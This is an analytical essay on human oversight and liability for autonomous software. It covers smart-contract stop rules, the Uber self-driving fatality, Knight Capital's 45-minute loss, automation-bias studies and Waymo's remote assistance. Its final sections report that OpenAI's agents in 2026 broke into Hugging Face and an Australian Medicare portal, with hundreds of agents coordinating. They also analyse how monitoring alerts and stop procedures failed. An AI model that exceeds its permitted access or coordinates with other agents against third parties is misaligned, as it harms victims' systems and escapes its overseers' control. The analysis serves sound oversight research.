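The complaint about standards is fair, but the one about immutable ledgers is mistaken, because a ledger that keeps every past entry can still run a smart contract with a pause function. Many contracts on Ethereum have one. The pause stops future transactions and leaves the record intact. Article 36 does rule out contracts with no administrator, but the objection to that is the commitment argument rather than a technical one. That argument is fairly weak for the farmer and the seed company. They know each other's names, have a written agreement and can go to court, so they have less need than anonymous traders for a program that nobody can stop.

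Some members of the European Parliament want to keep the article. In the *Draft Opinion of the Committee on Legal Affairs* (2026), Brando Benifei, who is responsible for the opinion, argues that deleting the article would remove minimum safeguards that keep such contracts secure and controllable. He accepts that lawmakers should deal with the legal uncertainty, but not by abolishing the whole framework. His committee only advises the two committees that lead on the proposal.

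Article 36 therefore remains in force for now. The Omnibus that postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties was a separate law and did not change Article 36. The EU's national governments agreed their negotiating position on the data proposal on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reported that talks would begin only once Parliament had agreed its own position. Until then, a vendor building a data-sharing contract must still include a stop function, although the law may soon drop that requirement.

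### Wyoming's condition for a company run by code

Wyoming addressed the question through company law. Since July 2021, a DAO has been able to register there as a limited liability company, so its members are not personally liable for its debts. The original law let members have the company "algorithmically managed", with smart contracts making the decisions, but only if those contracts could be "updated, modified or otherwise upgraded". The legislature revised the law in 2022, and the condition now appears to cover every smart contract such a company uses.

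Wyoming's condition is stricter than Article 36, because it requires that the code be replaceable, whereas a contract with only a pause function would satisfy the European stop requirement. The stricter rule makes sense for a company. A court may order the company to pay a creditor, or its members may vote to change how they share profits, and code that nobody can alter might prevent it from doing either.

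Wyoming's rule is also easier to avoid. It applies only to groups that want the state's protection from personal liability, much as Malta's rules apply only to developers who want a certificate. Malta can waive its requirement for a power to intervene. A DAO that prefers immutable contracts can choose not to register in Wyoming, but its members then risk personal liability, as Arbitrum's token holders did in New York.

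## Liability on companies rather than overseers

Supporters of company liability are more concerned with who pays for the harm autonomous software causes than with who should be able to change it, which is mostly what arguments about administrators, councils and immutable code address. They would let firms supervise the software much as they like, provided that those who build and run it compensate the people it harms, whether or not an overseer could have stopped it.

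If the home insurer's employee doesn't see Friday's alert until Saturday morning, the insurer has already lost 300,000 euros, probably several years of her salary. She didn't write the software, and her managers decided that one login was enough, although a second would have cost almost nothing. If the law holds her liable, the insurer can replace her and change nothing else. Making the insurer liable instead puts the cost on the company, which can prevent the next failure and insure against it.

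Many legal systems already make employers pay for harm that their employees carelessly cause at work. Company liability goes further, because the firm would pay even if no employee had been careless.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the person supervising an automated system can absorb blame much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. She calls such an operator a moral crumple zone, though the car's crumple zone protects the people inside, while the operator is harmed and the technology's reputation is protected.

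One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room lacked a direct gauge for a critical water level, so the operators relied on a reading from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps. Within two weeks, a newspaper blamed human error in a front-page headline, although managers had known for weeks about a clogged pipe and had kept the reactor running.

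Elish also examines Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, so the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to fly manually. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The angle became so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot began to correct the mistake, the warning started again. American news reports focused on the pilots, although Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors on other aircraft.

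Aviation rules reinforce this habit. American regulations make the captain directly responsible for the aircraft, even though software flies it most of the time. An autopilot meets its certification standard if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so if the handover then goes wrong, the pilot is the only one left to blame in the official explanation.

Operators do not always take the blame for accidents. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave at least six patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians could not have seen the fault, and investigators had traced it to the manufacturer before the story became public. This suggests that operators are most at risk of blame after a sudden, widely reported accident, before anyone has examined the design.

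Elish studies public blame rather than legal liability, and the few accidents she chose cannot show how often operators are blamed more than they deserve. The operators in those accidents were also partly at fault, and she accepts that the Air France pilots had enough information to recover.

### How oversight rules can excuse a bad system

Detroit police once arrested a man because facial recognition software had wrongly matched his face to a suspect's. The three companies behind the software and the police chief blamed the officers, and the chief said that the detective and the commanding officer had been disciplined. The chief had admitted that the software was wrong about 96 per cent of the time. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) argues that the chief and the companies were more responsible than the officers because they had chosen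 to use the software.

Green surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that most research suggests people cannot do this reliably. Requiring a human reviewer may therefore make things worse, because it lets an agency adopt software the agency could not otherwise defend and gives the agency someone to blame. Austria's employment service, for instance, praised its algorithm for precision but answered critics by calling it a mere "second opinion" for staff to review.

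Green would require agencies to explain in writing why an algorithm suits the task, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, before using the algorithm for important decisions. The public would then have to approve. He does not want governments to rely on algorithms alone, because a person who received a wrong decision would have nobody to ask about it.

His argument is weaker against a technical administrator than against a reviewer of individual cases. He uses "human oversight" to mean judgement at the moment an algorithm makes a particular decision. The insurer's employee has to notice that the total has doubled, which is easier than spotting one inflated claim among hundreds.

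### Nine jobs for one person

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, argue that lawmakers often add a person to a system without deciding what the person is for. They call one mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers add a human to make up for a machine's weaknesses and expect the strengths of both. But the combination can fail in ways that neither would alone, for example when control passes between them.

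"Humans in the Loop" distinguishes nine roles for a person in an automated system. She may correct errors, act as a backstop in an emergency, give reasons for decisions, or protect the dignity of the people affected. She may also be there to bear liability, stand in for human values, slow the process down, preserve a job, or help users deal with the machine.

These jobs need different resources and can conflict. Someone who corrects errors needs time, training and authority, none of which is needed to bear liability. Slowing the process down is useful before a home repossession but harmful during a theft. The insurer gave its employee the only login and no colleague to cover for her, so her main function is to take the blame, though the insurer may say she is there to catch errors. Crootof and colleagues want regulators to choose the role deliberately and to regulate the whole system, including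 the conditions in which the person works.

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) uses the theory of computation to separate three arrangements. In the simplest, a person monitors the system and has almost no effect on its results. In another, the software queries the person once, at the end, and her answer becomes the result. In the most involved, the software can query her repeatedly and use each answer in its next step. The paper argues that British and European law concentrates on certain arrangements that may not achieve what lawmakers want, and that many failures are outside the person's control. It recommends that the law assign responsibility according to the arrangement, to avoid "scapegoating". This position is more moderate than making companies liable for everything, since a person whom the software queries at every step might fairly be held responsible for some of the results.

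*Humans Outside the Loop*, an article in the Yale Journal of Law & Technology, proposes moving liability to the people who make design decisions before the software runs. It argues that existing law protects them too well, because contracts limit what developers owe and a victim may not be able to prove which firm caused the fault.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel, and her job was to watch the road and take over if the software failed.

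The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the label changed, the software disregarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. Uber also hadn't programmed it to expect pedestrians away from marked crossings, although the company trained its drivers to expect them.

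The software determined that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to wait one second before braking hard, in case of a false alarm and to let the driver react. After that second, it still did not brake hard, because Uber had ruled out emergency braking that could only make a crash less severe. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour.

Vasquez had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television programme. She looked up about a second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and avoid the crash.

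The National Transportation Safety Board named the safety driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the Uber test car crash that killed Elaine Herzberg. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and failure to guard against inattention, as well as Herzberg's decision to cross away from a crosswalk while apparently impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

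Uber had removed or neglected several safeguards before the crash. It disabled the Volvo's built-in automatic emergency braking during self-driving because the braking system's radar could interfere with Uber's own. When Volvo simulated the crash with its system switched on, the car missed the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations and slowed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. About five months before the crash, Uber had also stopped putting a second employee in each car. A camera filmed every driver, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and in late 2017 the company gave Vasquez a performance award.

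### One conviction

Prosecutors charged only Vasquez. The local county attorney's office had previously worked with Uber, so a prosecutor from another county, Sheila Polk, reviewed the case. In March 2019, Polk (2019) told the local office that she found no basis for holding the company criminally liable. The law firm Jones Day (2019) noted that she did not explain why. Meyer (2019) reported in Fortune that Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona test programme.

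Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to the Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. In July 2023, she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. The court can reclassify her felony as a misdemeanour if she completes probation.

Newsday (2023) reported her lawyers' claim that the programme was playing on a phone on the passenger seat while she read work messages on another. They also argued that Uber had made an eventual crash inevitable by leaving her alone in the car. The prosecutor replied that she had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road.

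Vasquez is a less sympathetic example than the operators at Three Mile Island, because she had a clear view, a brake pedal and enough time, and her employer had forbidden phones. She deserved some of the blame, but it is harder to justify charging only her with a crime. Uber's changes probably made the next test car safer, which her conviction could not have done. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it restored the second employee, kept Volvo's emergency braking on and monitored drivers' attention in real time.

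Uber made these changes without facing criminal charges, so the case doesn't show that companies need the threat of prosecution to change. The settlement, the publicity and the loss of its Arizona programme may have been enough. The case also doesn't show that the threat of punishment keeps overseers attentive, because Uber's rules already treated using a phone while operating the car as one of the most serious disciplinary offences.

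### Britain's immunity for the person in the driving seat

The United Kingdom's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* protects the overseer from some criminal liability. Under the Act, a person is the "user-in-charge" if she sits where she could control an authorised self-driving car while its self-driving feature is engaged, but isn't controlling it. She commits no offence arising from the way the car drives, so she cannot be prosecuted if it runs a red light.

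The Act passes responsibility to companies. Every authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", often the manufacturer, which is responsible for how the car drives. The law firm Shakespeare Martineau explains that a vehicle that can travel with nobody in charge on board must also have a licensed operator to oversee it. Using a vehicle with neither a driver nor licensed oversight is an offence.

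The user's immunity can continue after she takes back control. If the car hands over while travelling too fast for the bend ahead, for example, she is protected from prosecution for the result unless her driving after the handover fell below the standard of a careful and competent driver. She can also keep her immunity if she relied on an authorisation that the government has since changed or withdrawn.

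The immunity covers the way the car is driven, including its signals and lights, but not the driver's condition or qualifications, so she can still be prosecuted for being drunk. She also keeps a driver's other duties, such as having insurance. If the car signals that she must take over, she is responsible for the driving, like any other driver, once the time allowed for taking over has passed.

Vasquez would not have qualified for the immunity, because the Act treats a car as driving itself only if nobody has to watch it or the road in order to intervene immediately, and Uber's test car needed someone to do this. A manufacturer therefore can't obtain authorisation for a car that depends on constant human attention. But the immunity still doesn't cover test drivers, who supervise the least reliable software.

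The immunity concerns criminal offences. Compensation falls under a British law of 2018. When an insured car causes a crash while driving itself, the insurer must pay the victims and can recover the money from whoever was at fault. As with Germany's strict liability for vehicle keepers, victims do not have to prove that a supervisor was careless.

The user-in-charge provisions did not take effect when the Act became law in May 2024. Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act* points out that the Act is light on detail and needs many further regulations. In 2025, the government said it aimed to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027, so no court has tested how it divides liability between user and company.

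### Software as a product in EU law

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. A 1985 directive continues to govern earlier products. The new directive expressly counts software as a product, whether it runs on a device or over the internet. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

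The victim must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but doesn't have to prove fault. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and may presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, if the technology makes this excessively difficult to prove and the victim shows that it is likely.

Under the 1985 rules, a manufacturer could defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after it released the product. The new directive removes this defence for several kinds of defect that arise while the manufacturer still controls the product, including faulty software updates and missing updates needed for safety. A manufacturer has control for this purpose as long as it can supply updates itself or through someone else. If it sends a faulty update three years after a sale, it is liable as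 if it had sold the product with the fault.

Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then puts it into use or on the market, also becomes liable as its manufacturer. Product safety rules determine which modifications are substantial. Where those rules set no threshold, a modification is substantial if it alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk. The modifier can escape liability by proving that the harm came from a part the modification did not affect.

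The directive entitles only natural persons to compensation, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss of non-professional data. It does not cover purely financial losses, which make up most of the harm caused when software handles money.

### Patching the insurer's software

The insurer therefore couldn't use the directive to recover its 25,000 euros an hour from the firm that wrote the claims software. Any recovery would depend on its contract with that firm, and software contracts commonly cap the developer's liability. A claimant who went without a hotel room and fell ill in a flooded house has suffered an injury, but would still have to show that the software was defective and that the delay caused the illness.

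Suppose the insurer bought the software in 2027 and the employee can change it. If she caps payments using a setting that the developer provided, she is using the product as designed. If she installs a patch that the developer wrote, the developer remains liable for any defect in it. If she rewrites the code that reads the repair-cost list so that it handles the new format, she is restoring the original performance. A court would probably not call that change substantial, unless her version created a new danger.

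The result could differ if she made a more ambitious change, such as adding a function that tells claimants whether their damaged home is safe to sleep in. The software would then have a purpose that the developer never assessed, and wrong advice could kill someone. If a family stayed in a house with a cracked gas pipe because of that advice, the insurer could be strictly liable as the manufacturer. She acted on the insurer's behalf, so a court would probably treat the insurer as the modifier.

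A freelance administrator might not have that protection. The directive applies to natural persons as well as companies, so someone who substantially modifies a client's software in the course of business could personally become its manufacturer and be strictly liable for injuries, all for a modest monthly fee. Supporters of company liability want the opposite. The problem would affect a role like Malta's, in which the administrator may have to rewrite code. A careful freelancer would insist that the client or the developer approve the change and insure her, or would stop the software and wait.

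### Becoming the provider under the AI Act

Article 25 of the AI Act has a similar rule for regulatory duties. A company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one already on the market, or substantially modifies one that remains high-risk. It also becomes the provider if it changes the purpose of another AI system so that the system becomes high-risk. The original provider is then no longer the system's provider, but must supply information and technical access unless it had clearly ruled out changing the system into a high-risk one.

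The Act defines substantial modification differently from the directive. Under the Act, a change is substantial if the provider did not foresee it in the original conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the Act's requirements) and it affects the system's compliance or the purpose that the provider had assessed. An administrator's change could therefore be substantial under one law and not the other.

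The insurer's claims software probably isn't high-risk, so an ordinary patch would not trigger Article 25. If the insurer adapted the software to price health insurance, which is a high-risk use, it would become the provider. From December 2027, the insurer would then have to manage the risks, document the system and assess its conformity. Article 25 gives victims no right to compensation. But if the insurer broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of injury that occurred, the Product Liability Directive would let a court presume that the software was defective.

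In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. Depending on national law, it could have helped people with financial losses or discrimination claims, which the Product Liability Directive does not cover. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

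The withdrawal of the proposed EU AI Liability Directive left a gap for victims, but the directive would still have left attention on overseers. A claimant suing a company that used a high-risk system could have relied on the company's failure to monitor or suspend the system as instructed. Although the company would have paid any damages, the case would often have depended on what one employee did.

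### Whether anyone inside the company feels responsible

The main objection to company liability is that a company has no conscience and can't go to prison. If it pays for everything, each employee may assume that safety is someone else's job, and managers may treat compensation as a running cost. Elish accepts that it is reasonable to hold humans accountable, because machines cannot answer to society as humans can. Responsibility can also disappear inside an organisation. Uber's test division, for example, had no safety department and gave a safety manager's duties to its head of operations, who had no experience in safety management.

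Supporters reply that the law can make a senior person answerable as well as the company. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, Britain's new liability regime extends to the companies' "relevant senior decision-makers". Each company must nominate a manager who can be prosecuted if the company withholds safety information from the regulator or gives false information. Unlike a test driver, that manager can delay a launch or pay for a second person in the car. The company can still discipline or dismiss a careless overseer.

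Holding the company liable rather than the overseer works well for a car manufacturer or an insurer, because both have managers, assets and a regulator. It is less useful if the company is a start-up with no money, unless the law also requires insurance, and it does not help users of a smart contract with no company behind it.

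## Whether people can notice a failure and stop it in time

Compensation comes after the loss, and how large the loss grows depends on how soon someone stops the software. Pressing the button is usually the quickest part. Before that, the failure has to produce a signal, and someone has to notice it, understand it and decide what to do. Afterwards, the command needs time to take effect. If the harm continues at a steady rate, then roughly:

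loss = rate of harm × (signal + notice + understand + decide + act + take effect)

Each term in the brackets is a length of time. The home insurer's Friday fault costs 25,000 euros an hour, or about 420 a minute, so a 45-minute delay would cost less than 19,000 euros. Suppose a worse fault makes the software pay out 10,000 euros a minute. The table compares a well-prepared insurer, which stops the payments in 5 minutes, with one that takes 45 minutes.

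| Step | What happens at the insurer | Prepared (minutes) | Unprepared (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | The monitor detects that payments are too high | 1 | 10 |
| Notice | The employee sees the alert | 1 | 12 |
| Understand | She works out that the alert is real | 1 | 12 |
| Decide | She chooses to stop, or waits for her manager | 0.5 | 6 |
| Act | She logs in and gives the command | 0.5 | 3 |
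| Take effect | The bank stops processing queued payments | 1 | 2 |
| Total | | 5 | 45 |
| Loss | | 50,000 euros | 450,000 euros |

A better stop button would shorten only one of these steps. Even an instant one would save the unprepared insurer only 30,000 of the 450,000 euros, while checking the totals every minute would save 90,000.

The formula is less useful when harm accelerates, because the last minutes then do far more damage than the first. It also applies only when there is still something to stop. A thief who empties a smart contract in a single transaction has finished before any alert arrives, so only a limit set in advance can reduce the loss.

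### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, an American stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost more than 460 million dollars in about 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission investigated, and its *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) records almost every step of what happened. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

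The fault was in a router, a program that split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. It still contained an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight had moved the counter that this function used to detect when an order was complete, and had never tested the function again. In late July 2012, a technician installed new code on the router's servers but missed one of the eight, and no second technician checked the work. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on the old function, so on the missed server that setting started the old function.

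Knight had a sign of the problem before it lost any money. Starting at 8:01 that morning, 89 minutes before the market opened, an internal system sent 97 emails to a group of staff, naming the router and the old function. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff did not generally read them.

The eighth server then began sending orders without stopping. It made about four million trades in 154 stocks to fill 212 customer orders. Senior staff noticed the problem quickly, when they saw a large position building up in one account at the market open, but they took much longer to understand it. The account held positions from several sources, and the monitoring screen did not show the account's limits. The screen also gave no automatic alerts and lagged when trading was heavy.

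Knight's technology team looked for the cause while the router stayed connected to the market. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Those servers still held the old function, and incoming orders now triggered it there as well.

The SEC concluded that Knight needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Knight did not need to know the cause to disconnect it. The loss averaged about 10 million dollars a minute, so if it built up evenly, disconnecting after five minutes would have limited it to about 50 million dollars.

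An automatic limit could have been faster still. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the positions collected, but nothing happened when the account exceeded it. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of stocks it did not want and short positions of about $3.15 billion in others. If those positions had grown at an even pace, they would have passed $2 million in less than a second.

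### What trading rules require

The United States already had a rule against this kind of failure. The Market Access Rule, which the SEC adopted in 2010, requires brokers to have controls that block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, are clearly wrong in price or size, or look like duplicates. These checks apply before an order reaches the market, so they do not depend on a person noticing the error. Knight paid 12 million dollars in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

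The rule puts the controls under the broker's direct and exclusive control, with limited exceptions, so a customer who trades through the broker cannot normally switch them off. It also requires the chief executive to certify every year that the controls comply. In March 2012, Knight's chief executive signed a certificate saying only that the firm had "processes" to comply, without noticing that this differed from what the rule required. Certification does little if staff have not tested the system, and Knight's reviews had never considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

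European law also requires a manual stop. Article 12 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (European Commission, 2016) requires firms that trade by algorithm to have "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders at every trading venue they use. ESMA (2017), the European Union's markets regulator, considers this essential when an algorithm is not behaving as expected, but does not read the article as requiring a single button for all of a firm's systems.

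Cancelling unexecuted orders does not reverse completed trades or, by itself, prevent new orders. Knight's router kept sending orders that the market filled at once, so cancelling the unfilled ones would have achieved little. The same European regulation therefore also requires automatic throttles, which switch the trading system off after a set number of repeated executions until a designated employee turns it back on. Alerts from real-time monitoring must arrive within five seconds.

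The regulation also covers who can use the stop. Compliance staff, who check that the firm obeys the rules, must either have direct access to the kill function or be in direct contact at all times with someone who has it. Direct access is better because a trader whose bonus depends on the algorithm may hesitate to stop it, and telephoning that trader adds to the delay.

### Experiments on people who watch machines

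Knight's staff were slow partly because their tools were poor. Experiments support much of Green's conclusion that people cannot reliably oversee algorithms, but they also show that people help under certain conditions.

A reliable automated aid can make people worse at noticing what it misses. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, gave 80 students a simulated flying task. Some had only the instruments, which were always right, and the others also had an automated aid that was usually right. Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the events it failed to point out, while those without it missed 3 per cent of the same events.

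Professional training reduces this effect but does not remove it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast scans with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. Twelve suggestions were wrong. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct, and about 20 per cent of the time when it was wrong. Accuracy among the most experienced fell from 82 to 46 per cent. They had the scan in front of them and the skill to read it, so the suggestion itself must have misled them.

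Doctors who have studied AI also follow its mistakes. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, randomly divided 44 doctors in Pakistan into two groups and gave them six written cases with advice from a language model. One group received correct advice throughout, and the other received deliberate errors in three cases. Average diagnostic scores were 85 per cent with correct advice and 73 per cent with the errors. The trial was small, the cases were invented, and the doctors could choose whether to consult the advice.

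People in these experiments had minutes to make a judgement, but a driver taking over a car may have only seconds. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, put 26 drivers in a simulator and asked them to resume control when there was no emergency. The drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds to do so, and were generally slower if they had been reading. The average time would be a poor basis for a safety rule, because the car must keep driving safely until even the slowest driver has taken over.

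Drivers can also fail to intervene while watching the road. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, had drivers supervise a highly reliable car on a test track for about half an hour, until it failed to avoid an obstacle. Of 76 drivers, 21 crashed although they were looking at the obstacle. They had been told about the system's limits, and reminders had kept their attention on the road. Apparently they expected the car to steer around the obstacle. A camera that checks where a driver is looking would not detect this failure, which differs from that of the Uber test driver in Arizona, who was looking at her phone.

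People overseeing software agents have more time, but also far more actions to check. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, Anthropic (2026) examined how people supervise its programming agent. New users let the agent act without step-by-step approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40 per cent. They also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for newer users. This suggests people move from approving each step to watching for trouble. However, the figures do not show whether users interrupted at the right moments, and Anthropic was studying its own product.

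The best evidence on when human involvement helps is *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a review that pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did slightly worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The combination did better than either alone where people outperformed the AI, and worse than the AI alone where the AI outperformed people. An overseer is therefore most useful when she has information the software lacks. For example, the insurer's employee may know that the supplier changed its price list on Friday.

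Design can also direct people's attention to where it is most needed. In a Swedish trial of more than 105,000 women (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), AI sorted breast scans by risk. One radiologist read most of the scans and two read those with the highest risk, while in the comparison group two radiologists read every scan. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per thousand women with AI support and 5.0 without it, with 44 per cent less reading and almost the same rate of false alarms. They made the final decisions, but the trial did not test how well they would catch a sudden failure of the sorting software.

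Making people think before they accept a system's advice can also help. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested 199 people on decisions with an AI adviser. People followed wrong advice less often if they had to make their own decision first, ask for the advice, or wait for it. They also liked these designs least, so an organisation that judges its oversight tools by user satisfaction may remove the ones that reduce errors.

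### When every vehicle asks for help at once

An overseer who handles one request well can still fail when hundreds arrive at once. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at junctions and blocked traffic. The company suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next day.

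Waymo's cars treat an unlit traffic light as a four-way stop, and sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that this is right. In *Autonomously Navigating the Real World* (2025), Waymo said that its cars crossed more than 7,000 unlit junctions one Saturday, but that requests for confirmation spiked. The backlog delayed replies, and some cars waited in the road for an answer.

In February 2026, Waymo told the US senator Edward Markey that it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one for every 43. That may be plenty on an ordinary day. If one assistant looks after 40 cars, each car asks for help once every two hours, and each answer takes 30 seconds, the assistant is busy for 10 minutes in every hour. If a blackout makes each car ask every 10 minutes, an hour's requests take two hours to answer. Thirty minutes into the blackout, a car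 that asks for help would wait half an hour for a reply.

Doubling the staff would only just keep up with that load. Waymo instead chose to send its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross unlit junctions more decisively. It had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its service was smaller. A precaution that works when vehicles fail independently can cause a queue of requests when one cause affects them all. A German supervisor who has to release each manoeuvre for a fleet of shuttles could face the same problem.

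### AI agents in the summer of 2026

In 2026, OpenAI's agents repeatedly gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during the company's internal training and testing. Two cases have detailed public timelines. One involved Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The other involved a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The Australian government said the harm at the portal was minor, and OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had reached patients' records.

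| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 11–13 July | 18 June (19 June in Australia) |
| OpenAI noticed | Alert on 19 July, link to Hugging Face found on 20 July | By 12 August |
| Stop | Many runs ended by 12 July; OpenAI began stopping the remaining tests on 19 July | No stop in response, because OpenAI noticed weeks later |
| OpenAI told the victim | 20 July | 10 September |
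| Public disclosure | Hugging Face on 16 July, OpenAI on 21 July | Late September, by the prime minister |

People at OpenAI noticed and partly understood warning signs before the attack on Hugging Face, but decided to continue testing. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, a monitoring tool reported unusual network activity, which staff traced to a cybersecurity test of the same kind. The on-call staff advised that stopping the test was unnecessary. After another alert on 5 July, responders took an affected internal service offline, but OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

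Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimated that about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately were exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators came from METR and Redwood Research, which study AI risks. They found that the attack activity fell sharply on 12 July, when many of the agents' runs had ended and the attack had produced little that the agents could use. The drop came a week before OpenAI began shutting the tests down.

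Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the company had detected the intrusion that week and removed the attackers from its systems. The attack ended two days after Hugging Face detected it, according to the Wall Street Journal, as cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. Hugging Face could revoke its own passwords and rebuild its own servers, but only OpenAI could switch off the agents. Hugging Face did not know whose agents they were, so it could not ask anyone to do this.

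On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 Universal Time, this time about activity inside the company's own systems. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. They linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day, when the two companies compared the stolen credentials each had found.

It is unclear who at OpenAI had the final say over a stop before it introduced its new procedure. On-call staff advised on stopping in June, and responders carried out the stop in July. OpenAI says it is still clarifying who may pause or end such activity. Under the new procedure, staff are paged at any hour for the most serious alerts and may end the experiment. If the teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also building a way to end tests automatically when nobody responds.

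In June, staff who saw no clear need to stop the test let it continue. Under the new rule, they would have to show that the alert was a false alarm before continuing. The procedure allows monitors up to 30 minutes to send a notification, so a pause could come an hour after the first sign. That would have been quick enough on 11 July, when more than 11 hours passed between the agents' first access to Hugging Face's internal data and their first command on one of its servers. At Knight, the whole loss occurred within 45 minutes, so a pause after an hour would have been too late.

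OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. The company made this assessment with hindsight. Staff would still have had to act on the page, and the staff on call in June also had an alert.

### The 84 days before Australia heard

Nobody noticed the Medicare breach while it was happening. OpenAI found it in a review of past activity that the company began after the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" if the company had not reported it, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. OpenAI could have ended the run and Services Australia could have taken the portal offline, but neither knew about the breach at the time.

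Both sides then added further delays. OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August but took four more weeks to report it, because it wanted to understand the facts first, Kwon said. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reported that OpenAI emailed an address for public tip-offs, which staff checked once a day. Services Australia first saw the message almost 36 hours after it arrived. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email, according to government documents released in November and reported in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

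By then, stopping the agent would have been pointless, but the delay still mattered because the portal had a weakness that anyone else could have used. Services Australia could not fix that weakness until it knew about it. An agent's operator cannot secure the victim's systems against the next intruder; only the victim can, so a prompt report reduces harm even after the software has stopped.

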